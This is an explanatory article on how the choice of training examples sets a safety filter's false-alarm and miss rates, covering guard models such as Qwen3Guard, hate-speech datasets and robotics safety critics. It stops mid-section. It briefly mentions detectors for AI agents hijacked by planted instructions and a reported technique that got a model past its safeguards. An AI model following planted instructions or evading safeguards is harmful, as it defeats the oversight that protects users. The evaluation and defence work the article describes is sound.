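# How the choice of training examples sets a safety filter's false alarms and misses

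## Safety filters, their two kinds of error, and three ways to choose training examples

A safety filter is a learned model that decides whether to allow or block an input, an output or an action. Social media companies use these filters on posts, AI developers use them on language models' prompts and responses, and robotics engineers put them between a controller and a machine. A filter learns from examples that people or other models have labelled harmful or safe. Because nobody can label everything, someone has to choose the examples, and that choice affects how readily the filter blocks. Developers sometimes set that level of caution on purpose, but often it is an unintended result of the training data.

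Facebook and Instagram users produced hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, and Meta removed less than 1% of them, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Automated systems and human reviewers share the work of deciding what to take down, so Meta's error figures describe the two together.

A guard model is a filter that screens a language model's text. It may read the user's request, the model's answer or both. When it blocks something, the user usually sees a refusal, and *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) starts from this setup. The AI company Anthropic uses a milder approach for its model Claude Fable 5. It sends blocked requests to a less capable model, which answers instead (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

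For actions, the standard definition comes from robotics. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) describes an automatic process that monitors a system while it runs and changes the intended action when necessary to prevent a catastrophic failure. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that an alarm prevents nothing unless some component has the authority to act on it. Engineers can derive some of these filters from known equations of motion. Where they lack the equations, they can train a safety critic, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) is a learned estimate of how likely a state or action is to lead to failure. The critic has to look ahead because a drone flying at a wall too fast to stop is already unsafe, even if it has hit nothing. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training such a critic, treats the critic's output as a practical estimate and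 not as a formal certificate, because the training target and the approximation both introduce error.

The three settings are similar enough to share one vocabulary. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) presents its guardrails for language-model agents as a generalisation of the safety filters used in control engineering.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A typical filter scores each input by how dangerous it appears and blocks every input that scores at or above a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more harmful inputs and more safe ones.

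A safety filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a safe input that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe inputs that it blocks. A miss is a harmful input that gets through, and the miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that do. Papers also often report recall, the share of harmful inputs that the filter catches, and precision, the share of blocks that are correct. A miss rate of 10% is a recall of 90%. Caution is how readily a filter blocks at its working threshold. More caution brings more false alarms and fewer misses.

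Too much caution makes a system less useful. Hsu and colleagues note that a robot can avoid every collision by never moving, and that early self-driving prototypes would give up on merging into moderate traffic and take the off-ramp instead. Still, a developer may reasonably want a lot of caution. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block requests that it knew were probably harmless, and told users about it. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much larger than at any earlier launch. At release in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average.

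The practical effect of a given level of caution depends on prevalence, the share of inputs in real use that are harmful. Suppose a filter sees 1,000,000 inputs, of which 0.5% are harmful. It catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the safe ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Safe | 49,750 | 945,250 | 995,000 |
| Total | 54,250 | 945,750 | 1,000,000 |

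Only 4,500 of the 54,250 blocks are right, about 8%. Yet the filter classifies 95% of all inputs correctly, and a filter that blocked nothing would score 99.5%, which is why overall accuracy is close to useless here. In general, with prevalence π, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter's precision rises to about 95% because a much smaller share of the inputs are safe. To reach 90% precision at the original prevalence with the same recall, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of its current rate.

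In the third quarter of 2025, roughly one in ten of Meta's removals was a mistake, but mistaken removals came to less than one in a thousand of all content produced. By mid-2026, precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Even a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand can leave most interventions mistaken if attacks are rare. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a hypothetical defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 0.1% of legitimate interactions. If one interaction in a thousand is an attack, only 47.4% of its interventions are correct.

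Prevalence also changes over time. Meta's figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, which the company attributes to world events. Some of the increases it reported in late 2025 occurred because it had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work, which led them to label the measurement samples differently.

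Researchers often score how well a filter ranks inputs instead of fixing a threshold. One measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input gets a higher score than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another is average precision, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. Unlike average precision, the AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, so a filter with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms for each true one when harmful inputs are rare. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this on detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which planted instructions have taken over the agent. These detectors alert an analyst after the session instead of blocking anything, but they make the same two errors. One had an AUROC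 of 0.879, yet it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of sessions contained attacks.

### Why developers seldom label a plain random sample

The obvious way to train a filter is to draw inputs at random from real use and label them, but this yields few harmful examples. At a prevalence of 1%, 1,000 labels yield about ten (Silcock and Löwe, 2026, *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*). Many kinds of harm are much rarer. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which describes how OpenAI built its moderation model, reports self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate in 0.017%. Collecting 1,000 examples of self-harm at that rate would take 2.5 million labels.

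So developers search for harmful examples, and their search method biases what they find. Silcock and Löwe illustrate this with a search for news coverage of contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to be a useful keyword. "Birth control" seems precise, but articles that use the phrase lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, which a researcher would be unlikely to guess in advance. Random sampling is the only way to start without such a bias, but harmful examples are too rare for it to be practical.

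### Three sampling designs

On-distribution sampling means labelling inputs in the proportions in which they occur in real use. YouTube does this to measure how much rule-breaking video people watch. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, it samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and works out the share that broke the rules. The best reason to sample this way is that the error rates measured are the ones users will meet. The sample can also be used later to correct a classifier's errors statistically, because the correction methods need labelled data in which every item had a known chance of selection, which a keyword search can't supply. Markov and colleagues mostly sought out harmful and doubtful inputs, but they also kept a random stream so that part of their data would reflect real traffic.

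Coverage sampling spreads the labels evenly over a space of states or a list of categories, regardless of how common each one is. Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 learns from the list-based kind of data. The company writes rules about what to block and what to allow, then builds training data from them. The case for coverage is strongest where a rare failure would be a disaster. A random sample of driving, for example, contains almost no near-crashes. Hsu and colleagues observe that many dangerous events are unlikely because they are extreme, so a statistical assessment can pass a system that fails every time one occurs.

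The list matters a great deal, though. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company added detailed exemptions for benign uses to its rules, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, fallbacks to the weaker model on biology requests dropped by about 85%. The announcement is vaguer about misses, stating that Anthropic verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful content and on professional research with dangerous uses.

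Adversarial sampling looks for inputs that the current filter gets wrong or is likely to get wrong. Sometimes people find these inputs by attacking the filter. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier to target that behaviour. The classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic looks for such failures because attackers will look for them anyway, and it wants to find them first.

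Uncertainty sampling is an automatic version of this that takes less work. Developers label the inputs whose scores lie closest to the middle of the scale. Markov and colleagues combined it with the random stream and a stream of inputs that the current model already scored as likely harmful. About 40% of the inputs this mixture selected were harmful in some way, against 3.4% of a purely random sample, so finding each harmful example took far fewer labels.

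However, uncertainty sampling depends on the current filter being uncertain about the examples it gets wrong. Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments. The filter had to detect hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the training pool. Each run began with 100 labelled comments, half of them hateful, and every hateful one was aimed at Muslims. A selection method then chose 1,000 more comments to label over ten rounds. The model and the labelling budget stayed the same, and only the choice of examples varied. The table gives the share of hateful comments that the final filter caught, averaged over 25 runs.

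| How the method chose comments | Hate against Muslims caught | Hate against other religious groups caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49% | 17% |
| Closest to the middle of the scale | 10% | 2% |
| Farthest from anything labelled (Core-Set) | 30% | 16% |
| Least like the labelled set (discriminative active learning) | 53% | 55% |

The classifier whose only examples of hate were anti-Muslim labelled other religious hate harmless with high confidence, so uncertainty sampling rarely selected it. The last method trains a second model to tell labelled comments from unlabelled ones and selects those it most confidently classifies as unlabelled, which comes closer to coverage. But Core-Set is also a coverage method, and it did no better than random selection on the omitted groups; the experiment doesn't explain why. These numbers warrant some caution. The test set held only 63 hateful comments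 from the omitted groups, precision stayed below 0.2 for every method, and on an easier task, sorting news by topic, every method except random selection recovered 86–91% of the omitted part. Still, the experiment shows that the choice of examples alone can raise recall on a kind of harm from almost zero to more than half.

### Ratio and composition

A sample can differ from real use in its class ratio, which is the number of harmful examples for each safe one, and in its composition, which is the kinds of harmful and safe examples it contains. These two differences are easy to confuse.

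Suppose a training set has 1,000 harmful and 9,000 safe inputs. Copying the harmful examples until there are 9,000 of them changes the ratio but adds no new kind of input. Replacing the safe inputs with 9,000 that resemble harmful ones, such as a nurse asking about the lethal dose of a drug, keeps the ratio but changes the composition completely. In the ideal case, a changed ratio shifts all scores in the same direction by an amount given by a formula, so moving the threshold undoes it. A changed composition can alter how inputs rank against each other, which moving the threshold can't correct.

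The choice of examples matters just as much when testing a filter. The detector with 12.2 false alerts for every true one flagged 11.8% of ordinary safe sessions and 38.7% of hard safe ones. Abbasi and colleagues held attacks at 2% of sessions and varied only the safe ones. Precision was 11.7% when all the safe sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safe inputs were in the test.

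Real training recipes tend to change both the ratio of harmful to safe examples and the composition of the examples. *Shieldstral* (2026), which trains a guard model to answer questions about a piece of text, raises the harmful share by duplicating each harmful example with a reworded question. It also adds hard safe examples by pairing text that breaks one rule with a question about a rule it doesn't break, so that the right answer is no. The active selection at OpenAI likewise raised the harmful share about twelvefold while favouring the kinds of input that the existing model rated as likely harmful or classified with low confidence. If a filter trained on such data raises too many false alarms, the ratio, the composition or both could be the cause.

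### Why the effect can go unnoticed

Developers commonly collect one set of labelled examples, shuffle it, train on most of it and test on the rest. The test examples then have the same ratio of harmful to safe examples as the training set, and the same kinds of each. If the collection left out a kind of harm, the test leaves it out too, so the results won't show whether the filter misses it. If the safe examples were all easy to classify, the measured false-alarm rate will be misleadingly low.

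Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving AI agents. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, none of the evaluations varied that share, and six reported no test on data from a second source. The researchers then ran such a test with a simple text classifier trained on AgentDrift, a collection of agent sessions. It reached an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out AgentDrift sessions but only 0.520, barely better than chance, on a different collection, AgentDojo. The same kind of classifier reached 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so that collection wasn't too hard to learn. Each classifier had mostly learned how its training collection was made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary safe training sessions and in under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in nearly every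 hijacked session and in no session without an attack.

A threshold can have the same bias. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. When they held out one field of work, such as email or coding, along with all its tools, one detector's false-alarm rate rose from 12–32%, depending on the field, to 50–72%, even though the threshold had not changed.

Tests can also overstate a filter's errors. *Evaluating Deception* warns that a filter may wrongly block a larger share of safe cases chosen to be difficult than of typical traffic, so developers shouldn't use the false alarm rate from such a test to estimate the rate in typical traffic.

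A random sample from real use would reveal much of this, but estimating the miss rate takes far more inputs than estimating the false-alarm rate. In the worked example, 1,000 random inputs contain about 995 safe ones, and a filter with a 5% false-alarm rate will block around 50 of them, enough for a fair estimate. The same sample contains only about five harmful inputs, and a filter that catches all five could still have a miss rate of 10% or even 30%.

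## Changing only the ratio of safe to harmful examples: Qwen3Guard

The simplest way to change a training set is to alter the ratio of safe to unsafe examples while keeping the same kinds of examples. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team tried this for Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that check prompts and responses in up to 119 languages and dialects. In preliminary experiments, the team compared training on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples with training on twice as many safe examples as unsafe ones. The extra safe examples made the model more permissive, so it labeled some borderline test items safe instead of unsafe.

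### Using the effect to find controversial examples

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text that one reasonable policy would block and another would allow. The team had few examples of it, either from human annotators or from synthetic data, so it used the ratio effect to find more:

1. Split the training data into two equal parts, A and B.
2. Train two models on part A with different ratios of safe to unsafe examples, so that one leans strict and the other leans loose. Use a validation set to choose how far apart to push them.
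3. Run both models on part B. Where they agree, keep the label they share. Where they disagree, mark the item controversial.
4. Swap the parts, so that models trained on B label A.

Without the split, the model would tend to repeat labels it had already learned, hiding many of the disagreements. The team then used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to help clean up annotation errors.

The Qwen3Guard paper's description of step 2 contradicts its earlier finding that extra safe examples make a model more permissive. It says the strict model gets extra safe examples and the loose model gets extra unsafe ones. The earlier finding follows from Bayes' rule, as derived below, so the description probably has the two recipes swapped. The mistake wouldn't affect which items became controversial, since that depends only on whether the two models disagree. But anyone who wants to reproduce a strict model should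 add unsafe examples.

The finished Qwen3Guard gives all three labels, and developers choose whether to block controversial text (strict mode) or allow it (loose mode). The table shows the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 scores on prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so both false alarms and misses lower it.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |
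| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| Politically sensitive prompts in Chinese | 88.6 | 72.3 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 |

ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation have permissive labelling rules, so strict mode blocks many prompts that their annotators considered safe. Aegis has stricter rules, and loose mode does worse on it. The two modes score almost the same on HarmBench. This pattern suggests that the controversial label picks out text on which policies really differ, and not only text that is hard for the model to classify. If difficulty were the only factor, there would be little reason to expect one mode to win by 14 points on one benchmark and lose by 15 on another.

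With ordinary two-way labels, a smaller version of the model with 4 billion parameters scored 71.1 on ToxicChat and 86.1 on Aegis. With the controversial label added, it scored 80.9 on ToxicChat in loose mode and 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode, but it did worse than the two-way model in strict mode on ToxicChat and in loose mode on Aegis.

Qwen3Guard's headline averages use the score from whichever mode did better on each benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that average is 90.0 across seven English prompt benchmarks. Using either mode throughout gives about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival model, PolyGuard-Qwen. A developer who doesn't yet know which mode will suit their users should expect a score closer to 86.

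*TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested Qwen3Guard on prompts from Taiwan. Strict mode wrongly blocked 3.9% of the safe prompts, about three times as many as loose mode. Of strict mode's 21 false alarms, 18 involved politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The Taiwanese annotators considered this request ordinary civic discussion.

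### Why the ratio shifts every score

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A score of 0.60 therefore means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input x is harmful as a product of two terms:

odds that x is harmful = [P(x | harmful) / P(x | safe)] × [P(harmful) / P(safe)]

The left term, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common this input is among harmful inputs as among safe ones. The right term, the class odds, is the number of harmful inputs for each safe one.

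Now suppose a developer adds or removes safe examples at random. The class odds change, but the remaining safe examples are still typical of safe inputs, so the likelihood ratio stays the same. Writing the equation once for the training set and once for real use, and dividing one by the other, cancels the likelihood ratio:

real odds = training odds × (real class odds / training class odds)

Elkan (2001) proved an equivalent formula for probabilities in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The proof concerns true probabilities and assumes nothing about how a model learns, so a trained filter will follow the formula only as far as its scores are accurate.

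Doubling the safe examples halves the class odds. An input that scored 0.60 had odds of 1.5. Its odds fall to 0.75, which corresponds to a score of 0.43. If the filter blocks at 0.50, it used to block this input and now allows it. The table applies the formula to several scores from a filter trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples.

| Score after 1:1 training | Score if the safe examples are doubled | Real probability of harm if 1 input in 100 is harmful |
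|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.91 |

At a threshold of 0.50, doubling the safe examples changes the decision only for inputs that used to score between 0.50 and 0.67. Scores near 0 or 1 also shift, but not across the threshold. This matches the Qwen team's observation that borderline items changed.

By the same arithmetic, if one model trained on two safe examples for every unsafe one and the other on the reverse (illustrative ratios), they would disagree on inputs that a balanced model scores between 0.33 and 0.67. The two-model method picks out these inputs, which a single balanced model with two thresholds would in principle also find. But two separately trained networks also disagree by chance, so some of the controversial labels are probably noise.

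The last column of the table matters more for a filter in use. If 1 input in 100 is harmful, a filter trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples has to score an input at 0.99 before that input is as likely to be harmful as safe. At a score of 0.90, the probability of harm is about 8%.

Blocking at 8% isn't necessarily wrong, since a miss may be much worse than a false alarm. Elkan gives the rule for this. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best policy is to block whenever the real probability of harm is at least

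cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If prevalence is 1%, a filter trained on equal numbers of safe and harmful examples that blocks at 0.50 blocks everything with a real probability of harm of 1% or more. By Elkan's rule, that is the best policy only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Doubling the safe examples lowers the figure to about 50. A developer who chose equal numbers because they seemed neutral has in effect chosen how heavily to weigh misses against false alarms, probably without meaning to.

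### Correcting the ratio after training

Because the shift follows a known formula, a developer can undo it without retraining. Prior correction replaces each score with the probability that applies in real use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives a version for any number of classes, which multiplies the probability of each class by its share in real use divided by its share in training, then rescales the results to add up to one. For a score of 0.90 from the balanced filter, the harmful class gets 0.90 × 0.01/0.50 = 0.018 and the safe class gets 0.10 × 0.99/0.50 = 0.198. Rescaling gives 0.018/0.216, or 8%, as in the table.

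Threshold moving leaves the scores alone and changes the score at which the filter blocks. Suppose a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the filter should block when the real probability of harm reaches 20%. The real odds at that point are 0.25, and multiplying by 99 gives training odds of 24.75, so the balanced filter should block at a score of about 0.96. Correcting the scores and blocking at 0.20 gives the same decisions.

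The correction is easy for the many neural networks that end in a sigmoid, a function that turns the raw output into a probability. The raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to the raw output. For a move from equal numbers to 1 in 100, the raw output drops by ln 99, or about 4.6, for every input. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) derives the matching threshold for feed-forward networks with a sigmoid output. In its simulated experiments, leaving the mismatch uncorrected could make classification significantly worse.

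Statisticians have long used the same correction in case-control studies, where researchers collect set numbers of people with and without a disease. According to guidance from the software company SAS, this kind of sampling changes the model's constant term, called the intercept, but not the estimated effect of each variable. Until the analyst adjusts the intercept, the predicted probabilities and the false-positive and false-negative rates are wrong.

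The correction needs an estimate of prevalence, which may be uncertain. The statistics package Zelig accepts a range instead of a single value. If prevalence lies between 5% and 10%, a score of 0.95 from a balanced filter corresponds to a real probability between 50% and 68%. Other methods, such as the one in *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025), update the estimate as new inputs arrive. Changes in prevalence over time are often much smaller than the gap between training and use. The rise in violent content that Meta reported in 2026 multiplied the class odds by about 1.3, while moving from a balanced training set to a prevalence of 0.2% divides them by 499.

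Provost warned in 2000 that using standard classifiers on imbalanced data without adjusting the threshold "may well be a critical mistake". He noted that a simple calculation gives the right threshold if you know how serious each type of error is and what share of the data each class makes up.

That calculation assumes that the filter is calibrated, meaning that its scores are accurate probabilities for its training ratio. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that guard models built on language models often aren't. Suppose a filter gives a score of 0.99 to a group of inputs, of which only 80% are harmful in a balanced test. Prior correction to a prevalence of 1% turns 0.99 into 50%, but the true figure is about 4%. The error grows from 19 to about 46 percentage points because the formula magnifies even small errors in scores near 1.

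Developers can first try to repair the model's calibration. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a single constant, which developers choose using labelled validation data so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Contextual calibration adjusts for a language model's built-in bias towards one answer. It needs no validation set, which helps when a filter receives inputs unlike any its developers have labelled.

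A developer can also skip the formula and choose the threshold by trial. Elkan recommends this for naive Bayes classifiers, simple models that tend to rank examples correctly but usually give probabilities that are too extreme. The method also suits a filter with the same weakness. The developer can run the filter on a random sample of real traffic and raise the threshold until the filter blocks no more safe inputs than the service can tolerate. A few thousand labeled inputs are enough for this, but not for measuring misses.

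A guard model that answers in words still has a score that can be adjusted. Chu and colleagues' model writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and they used that token's probability as the score.

### What ranking measures hide

If changing the ratio only shifts the scores, the order of the inputs stays the same. AUROC and average precision depend only on that order, so neither would change on a given test set. A team that compares two training ratios by average precision could conclude that the ratio makes no difference, even if one filter blocks many more safe inputs at the threshold the product uses.

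An experiment by Chu and colleagues at Chunghwa Telecom Laboratories comes close to showing this. They adapted Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese slang and politics. Their main training set had 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them harmful, to match the share in real conversations with chatbots. For comparison, they trained on a balanced set of 2,336 prompts, and on a smaller balanced set that left out the harmful prompts a language model had written by altering safe ones. The table shows the number of errors on a test set of 532 safe and 133 harmful prompts, calculated from the published rates.

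| Training set | False alarms | Misses | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,267 prompts, 7% harmful | 1 | 8 | 0.970 |
| 2,336 prompts, 50% harmful | 5 | 5 | 0.950 |
| 1,078 prompts, about 50% harmful, none written by a model | 9 | 3 | 0.952 |

Balanced training made the filter more cautious, as the formula predicts, and barely changed average precision. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but that is only four more safe prompts flagged. The filter also missed three fewer harmful prompts.

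The experiment also changed more than the ratio. The two larger sets each had roughly 1,170 harmful prompts, but the balanced one had less than a tenth as many safe prompts as the other. With fewer safe prompts, a model may rank inputs slightly worse. That could explain why the model trained on mostly safe prompts had higher precision at most levels of recall, which a pure shift in scores wouldn't produce. The ratio also doesn't explain why one of the two balanced sets led to almost twice as many false alarms as the other, since their ratios were practically the same.

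Chu and colleagues took their ordinary safe prompts from those that automatic screening had rated low in toxicity. The false-alarm rate of 0.2% may therefore be too low for safe prompts that look harmful. A cleaner test of the ratio would draw two training sets of equal size from one large pool, then move one filter's threshold to see whether the difference between the filters disappeared. By the formula, a score of 0.93 from the balanced model should correspond to 0.50 from the model trained at 7%.

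### Weighting examples instead of adding them

A developer can also change the effective ratio by making some examples count more in training. SAS describes a method that gives each class a weight equal to its real share divided by its training share. If the training set is balanced but only 1% of real examples are harmful, each harmful example counts 0.02 times and each safe one 1.98 times. Elkan treats weighting, duplicating and deleting examples as ways to reach the same ratio, provided that deleting doesn't favour any particular kind of example. The same reasoning applies to a safety critic whose training batches contain a fixed share of failures.

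Large neural networks may respond less to example weights than this suggests. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) compares two forms of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates classes with a boundary. The strict form must classify every training example correctly, and making some kinds of example more common doesn't systematically move its boundary. The other form allows some errors but penalizes them, and its boundary does move, because errors in a crowded region add up to a larger penalty. A network large enough to fit all its training data resembles the strict form. Once its error on an example is close to zero, doubling that example's weight has almost no effect. Weights should matter more where examples conflict or training stops early.

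This is an argument by analogy, and there is little direct evidence on guard models. The Qwen team's result shows that the ratio can still affect a large language model, at least on borderline text, where labels are also most likely to conflict.

Production systems combine weighting with other changes. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model that developers retrain in rounds. The examples it got wrong are mostly harmful or mostly safe, so the method keeps a larger share of easy examples from the other class to offset them. Reversing this rule or dropping the easy examples made results worse. During reinforcement learning, the method penalizes misses more than false alarms and gives the most weight to examples the model still gets wrong. The larger penalty for misses acts like a change in the ratio of safe to harmful examples, but giving more weight to difficult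 examples also changes the makeup of each class.

### An alarming word

Every correction so far assumes that the inputs within each class stay typical of that class when the ratio changes. An example with a single word shows what happens when they don't.

Suppose an alarming word occurs in 90% of harmful traffic and 2% of safe traffic. Its likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.02, or 45, so seeing the word multiplies the odds of harm by 45. To reduce false alarms, a developer then collects safe examples that look harmful, until half of the safe examples in the training set contain the word. The harmful examples stay the same, so the word's likelihood ratio in the training set falls to 0.90/0.50, or 1.8.

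At a prevalence of 1%, the true chance that an input with the word is harmful is 31%. A filter trained on this sample at 1:1 gives such an input a score of 0.64, which prior correction turns into 1.8%. The developer could bring this figure up to 31% by raising the harmful share enough to multiply the odds by 25, but that would multiply the odds of every input by 25. The corrected score of inputs without the word would rise from 0.2% to almost 5%, although their true chance of being harmful is 0.1%.

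The sample can also cause the filter to rank inputs in the wrong order when there is more than one clue. Suppose a request to avoid detection appears in 20% of harmful inputs and 1% of safe ones, both in the sample and in real traffic, and is independent of the word within each class. The table gives the likelihood ratio for two inputs.

| Input | Real traffic | Training sample |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the word, no request to avoid detection | 36 | 1.5 |
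| Requests help avoiding detection, without the word | 2.0 | 4.0 |

In real traffic, the input with the word is far more likely to be harmful, but the filter ranks it lower. Any threshold low enough to block it also blocks the other input. Changing the class ratio multiplies both numbers in a column by the same amount, so it can't reverse their order. Average precision would reveal this error on a test set drawn from real traffic, but on one with the same selected safe examples, the filter's ranking would look correct.

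The developer could correct this sample by weighting individual examples. Safe examples with the word would get a weight of 0.02/0.50 = 0.04, and safe examples without it a weight of 0.98/0.50 = 1.96, which restores the likelihood ratio of 45. To do this, the developer must know that the word drove the selection and how often it occurs in safe traffic, which can't be estimated from the sample. If another model chose the examples for thousands of subtle reasons, the right weights may be unknown. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of input that the sample left out altogether.

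In Zadrozny's analysis, selecting examples by label alone changes the class ratio, and prior correction works. If selection also depends on the content, as with the alarming word, a model generally can't learn the right relationship without more information about how the examples were selected.

Selection can also depend on content alone. Suppose the developer had gathered and labelled every input containing the word, harmful or safe. About 31% would be harmful, which is the right probability for inputs with that word. Prior correction would wrongly reduce it to 1%, the share of harmful inputs in real traffic. Before correcting anything, a developer needs to know how the examples entered the training set as well as how many were harmful.

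Zadrozny tested the effect of selecting training examples by content on a standard data set of adults, making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. As the biased training set grew, logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a label directly, came closer to its performance on an unbiased sample, while the error rate of naive Bayes rose.

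## Hate speech detectors: posts found by keyword and posts drawn at random

Most public hate speech datasets began with a keyword search, because hateful posts are too rare to collect at random. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024) reports that hateful posts make up between 0.003% and 0.7% of posts on large platforms, depending on the platform and period. In English academic datasets, they make up 31% on average.

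In keyword sampling, which many papers call biased sampling, researchers choose words, hashtags or pages that tend to attract abuse and label only what the search returns. Boosted random sampling starts with a random draw and then adds posts that are more likely to be abusive. A widely used Wikipedia dataset, for example, combines random comments from discussion pages with comments by users Wikipedia had blocked. In *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), the difference is that boosted sampling applies its search criteria after a random draw, while keyword sampling uses them to make the draw.

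Boosted sampling and keyword search both raise the share of harmful posts, but a boosted sample still contains a lot of ordinary conversation. In a keyword sample, the safe posts also matched the search, so the model trains on few posts about anything else.

### Learning the topic instead of the abuse

Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, compared three boosted datasets with three keyword datasets. In the boosted datasets, 65–77% of the abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive terms. In the keyword datasets, only 33–51% did, and the rest conveyed abuse by other means, such as stereotypes or sarcasm. Abuse without such words should be harder to learn, and a simple classifier did score worse on two of the three keyword datasets. The exception was a set of 16,165 tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected in 2016, on which the classifier reached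 an F1 score of 80.5.

Wiegand and colleagues traced this high score to the search, which had brought in many sexist tweets about women as football commentators but few harmless tweets about football. The words most strongly associated with abuse in the dataset included "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the words most strongly associated with abuse were mostly swear words and slurs.

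The researchers then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive, so its false-alarm rate on this topic was at least two thirds. The search had collected too few safe tweets containing these words, which made the classifier too strict towards them. This is the reverse of the earlier example of the alarming word, where the developer collected too many safe inputs containing the word and the filter became too lenient.

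Authorship was also skewed, with one account writing 99% of the racist tweets and two accounts writing more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising those accounts' style. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on the other five datasets, its F1 score fell to between 53 and 62. Classifiers trained on the two largest boosted datasets scored about 85 on each other's data. To reduce the topic bias, the researchers suggested adding random tweets that contain the misleading words, since most of these would be harmless.

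These datasets also came from different websites, which could explain some of the gap. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, avoided this problem by applying both methods to the same pool of posts. On Wikipedia comments, the F1 score for the abusive class was 66 with boosted sampling and 52 with topic words. On a larger pool from Civil Comments, the scores were 34 and 29, respectively. They concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method, and the scores did differ more between the two pools than within either. But they tested each classifier on posts sampled in the same way as its training data, so the results show that abuse found by topic is harder to detect, but not how a classifier trained on it would treat ordinary posts.

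The choice of keywords can also raise the risk of false alarms for a particular group. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found that classifiers flagged tweets in language associated with Black users more often than those in language associated with white users. The paper suggests that over-sampling abuse may have produced too many false positives, and warns that the markers researchers use to find abuse may be part of a protected group's ordinary speech. Moving the threshold could offset the over-sampling, but it wouldn't stop the classifier from treating a dialect as a sign of abuse.

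Some later datasets spread this risk by using several methods to choose posts. *SemEval-2023 Task 10* (2023), a shared task on detecting sexism, used six techniques to choose 20,000 posts from Gab and Reddit. One required a sexist keyword, and another required both a sexist keyword and a topical one.

### Boosted samples have their own bias

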